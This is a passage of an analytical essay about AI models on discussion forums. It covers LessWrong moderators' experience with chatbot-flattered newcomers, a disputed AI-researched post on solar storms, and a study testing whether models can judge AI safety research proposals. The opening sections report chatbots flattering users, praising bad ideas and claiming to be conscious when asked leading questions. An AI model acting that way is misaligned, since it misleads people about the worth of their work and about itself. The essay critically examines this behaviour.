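The evidence on flattery comes mostly from moderators. In LessWrong's discussion of its March 2026 rules, one moderator described a "daily deluge of new users" who vouch for their posts but mostly submit slop. Some of these posts present a grand theory of consciousness, physics or AI that the author developed in long conversations with a chatbot.

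Justis Mills explained how this happens in a 2025 essay, commissioned by the team that runs LessWrong, for people who think they have awakened a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring from small clues what sort of person is writing. Its developers then train it further on people's ratings of its replies. As a result, it can work out what a particular user would like to hear. It sounds newly conscious to someone who asks leading questions about machine consciousness, and it becomes an enthusiastic assistant to someone who writes like a researcher close to a breakthrough, whether or not the idea is any good.

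Praise is useful only if good ideas receive more of it than bad ones. Suppose that one idea in 20 is good, and that a model praises 95% of the good ideas and 90% of the bad ones. An idea the model praises then has a 5.3% chance of being good, barely more than the 5% chance for any idea. If a colleague praises 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, an idea they praise has a 30% chance of being good. Mills argued that telling the model to be "brutally honest" doesn't help, because a critic who condemns everything is no more informative than one who praises everything.

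One commenter disagreed, arguing that if a model usually gives scores of 75 to 85, a score of 100 must mean something. That would be true if the score depended on the quality of the idea. But if Mills is right, it could just as easily depend on how much the author seems to want a high score.

Mills relied on stories people had posted on Reddit and on experience with the models of 2025, including a version of ChatGPT known for excessive flattery. Newer models may flatter less. A commenter objected that the essay joined two subjects, and that stories about people losing touch with reality were poor evidence against using a model to edit prose. That seems fair. Another commenter, who knew that GPT-4o was sycophantic, had used it to explore strange ideas and Claude to weed out the bad ones. The resulting LessWrong post had 35 karma. People who expect flattery can evidently work around it, but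 a newcomer just told that their theory is revolutionary may not know to expect it.

LessWrong's rejection notice gives newcomers much the same warning. It says that models tend to agree with whatever a user says, and that people whose post was rejected after they developed ideas about philosophy, physics or AI at length with a model will most likely not get approved on those topics. It advises them to try something much narrower. The moderators must have seen this pattern often to write it into a standard notice, but they haven't published how many rejected posts fit it.

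The EA Forum commenter who wanted people to answer hopeless posts was worried about authors who never learn what is wrong with their theory. Some people do listen to an explanation. One reader, who thanked Mills for saving their life, had been convinced by conversations with ChatGPT that it was truly aware and that they had come up with a brilliant theory that would win human rights for machines. An essay like Mills's also takes little of the moderators' time, because they can send the same link to everyone.

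It can't show anyone what is wrong with their own theory, though, and a reader can always decide that theirs is the exception. A commenter on the essay suggested a test people could apply themselves. If a chatbot ever convinced this commenter that they had gained some new power together, the commenter would try to use it to turn the price of a cup of coffee into much more on prediction markets. A moderator could similarly ask for one prediction that the theory makes and its rivals don't. Checking the prediction would take some work, but far less than refuting forty pages, and many authors would discover the problem with their theory while trying to write the prediction.

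The notice also reaches people who didn't use a model. One commenter said that moderators had rejected their post as machine-written when they "absolutely did not use an LLM", and asked which writing habits to avoid. Recipients can appeal by convincing the moderators that they are real, but the notice doesn't show them which passages looked suspicious.

### The solar storms dispute

Commenters on *Solar Storms* objected much more to its physics than to its account of American utilities. Croissanthology, who wrote the post, had known almost nothing about the subject and used models to find most of the reading. Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot of the research, Gemini drew a diagram of the storm, and several AI fact-checkers checked the post. A defender of the post said that a model had written essentially none of the text, so LessWrong's rules didn't require a label. Croissanthology still thanked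 Claude at the end. A moderator then curated the post and said they really liked well-researched posts of this kind.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has worked on the plasma physics of nuclear fusion, criticised the diagram. Among other errors, it centred the Earth's magnetic field on the sun. Croissanthology first defended it as a simplification and said the electric currents, which were the point of the picture, were correct. Heninger explained why they weren't. Croissanthology then asked Gemini to fix them, but this made the picture worse. Croissanthology left the original up with a note directing readers to the criticism.

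Another commenter, spot-checking the post, found that a footnote attributed $225 billion a year in losses from intellectual property theft to China, when the figure covered thefts by every country. Croissanthology deleted the sentence. Gwern argued that correcting individual errors missed the point, because if amateurs could find mistakes in the parts that were easiest to check, the engineering was probably worse. He couldn't tell what a person had checked and what had come straight from a model, so the post was worthless to him except perhaps for its links. He wanted experts to approve it before it appeared on the front page.

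The post's defender thought this was an exaggeration, and argued that if Gwern had learned nothing from the post, he should be willing to bet against its historical claims, such as the claim that 12 transformers failed in South Africa after storms in 2003. The defender also compared a model's research to research from newspaper articles, which LessWrong authors rely on all the time. Another commenter answered that newspapers check facts and can fire a reporter who invents them. The commenter added that readers know roughly how newspapers mislead people, but can't easily guess where a model will go wrong.

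Many of the historical claims could be true, as the defender expected, but a reader would have to check each one to find out which are. Gwern's advice to disregard the post is sensible for readers who don't have time to do that.

Heninger then showed the post to Jason Derr, a friend who studies the space physics behind auroras, and reported that Derr found the plasma physics mostly wrong. The post confused storms in the sun's atmosphere with storms in the Earth's magnetic field. It described the direction of the arriving magnetic field as a coin flip, though scientists can learn a good deal about it by watching an eruption leave the sun. It also said that only one suitable satellite was in position to give a warning, when there are several relevant ones. Croissanthology had found "surprisingly little research" on the subject, but Derr recommended 11 papers and called the list sparse.

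These criticisms don't refute the post's main warning. Heninger agreed that solar activity can have major effects on power grids. But neither he nor Derr claimed expertise on the rest of the post, and no transformer engineer took part in the discussion, so the claims that matter most for policy went untested, including how many transformers a storm would destroy and whether a $500,000 device would protect them.

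The moderator who had curated the post partly backed down. They wrote that the best number of mistaken recommendations is probably not zero, which is reasonable, since a moderator who avoided all risk of a mistake would recommend very little. They also proposed thinking harder about which subjects could contain errors that are hard to verify, and being clearer about how far they could vouch for a post. By then, LessWrong had emailed the post to subscribers without a warning at the top, so anyone who read only the email saw the recommendation but not the corrections.

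A commenter suggested a better explanation for the failure than carelessness. LessWrong has few experts on some subjects, and an expert's upvote looks the same as one from a reader who enjoyed the prose. If all votes count equally, a post that 98 readers upvote and two physicists downvote has a score of 96. The site gives more weight to votes from users with high karma, but someone can earn karma by writing about AI and know nothing about magnetic fields. The commenter proposed a separate vote for people who can confirm that a post is mostly accurate, with a penalty for abuse. Moderators could then treat many ordinary upvotes and no confirmations as a warning.

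Croissanthology later regretted publishing without first consulting academics, and planned to revise the post with their help. One reader had assumed from the post's authoritative style that the author was an expert. Readers used to have some reason to assume this, because writing a long technical post required research. Models have weakened that reason, even when a person writes every sentence.

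### Models as reviewers

Models could also improve a forum's reasoning. People can dictate ideas they would never have found time to write up, and an outsider can start a discussion on a subject the regulars have neglected. Despite its errors, *Solar Storms* gave LessWrong's readers a reading list from a specialist who was happy to talk to them. But more posts need more reviewers, and models could do some of the reviewing if they could do it well.

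In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether they could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, varying the papers they showed it to get a wider range of ideas. Someone typing a question into a chatbot would probably skip that step, but the proposals were otherwise much like what a forum might receive from people who use a model for research ideas.

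Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (like a typical model's output) to 5 (like the work of a full-time safety researcher). Four people scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

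When researchers working alone chose between two proposals, a researcher from one pair agreed with a researcher from the other only 53% of the time. They may still have had some ability to tell which proposal was better. If one proposal really is better, and two independent judges each identify it 62% of the time, they will agree about 53% of the time. But such judges are weaker than the five readers in the earlier example, and a majority of five would be right only about 72% of the time.

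Discussion seems to have helped in one respect. Baig and colleagues found that when researchers felt strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, although overall agreement fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. The comparison was between researchers who had held separate discussions, so the rise does not come from two people talking each other into the same mistake. Some of the initial disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a conversation can quickly correct. There were few comparisons, so the rise could be partly chance. If it is real, the researchers came away with a better sense of which of their judgements to trust, and forum comments may do the same for users.

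For the final test, the researchers kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one person scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal as that person 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one would reach 60%. Fable 5 may have done better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it also improved in a second version of the test. But the result is weak evidence that it can judge research at all.

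The comparison between models and people was somewhat uneven. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers had been able to talk to one another and the models hadn't. One of the paper's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Nobody in the thread had tried having copies of a model discuss them, but the author doubted it would help much, since a good model should make better use of the same time by reasoning alone.

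A model's stated probability that one proposal was better could change by up to 25 percentage points when the two switched places. The researchers averaged the results for both orders, but a forum that asked a model only once would get an answer that depended partly on which post came first. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they, like the humans, were told not to focus on that. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 matched the experts 69% of the time. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched them on only about 4 of the other 18.

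Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this one. The weakest model scored below 50%. That may be bad luck, but a model could also score below 50% by consistently selecting for something that experts don't value, such as a close answer to the question.

Models have done better where a result can show whether they were right. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, had a score to aim for. In *TASTE*, the only standard was other people's opinions, and many arguments on LessWrong have no better test. The people judging in *TASTE* also had little time to form an opinion. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models with people at designing experiments, gives its experts much longer. It recruited 24 people with direct experience of the problems and paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours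 before they started. At least two people attempted each task, without AI help in designing the experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard.

A forum can't easily make up for weak reviewers by using more of them. Five models that were each right 60% of the time would reach 68% by majority vote if their errors were independent, which is still below the human estimate. Models trained on much of the same text are unlikely to make fully independent errors. *Solar Storms* got past several AI fact-checkers before a physicist looked at it.

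One LessWrong user proposed giving each model a permanent account on the site, with its own memory and karma. Whenever someone posted text that a model had helped write, that model's account would investigate and state whether it endorsed the result. Over time, readers could learn which models' endorsements to trust. But the account would run on the same model that helped write the text, so it would tend to miss that model's errors. A different model would be a better checker, and a person who knows the subject would be better still. For now, a model would be more useful to LessWrong's moderators if it picked out the claims in a post that need a specialist's review, so that they could find a specialist before recommending the post to everyone.
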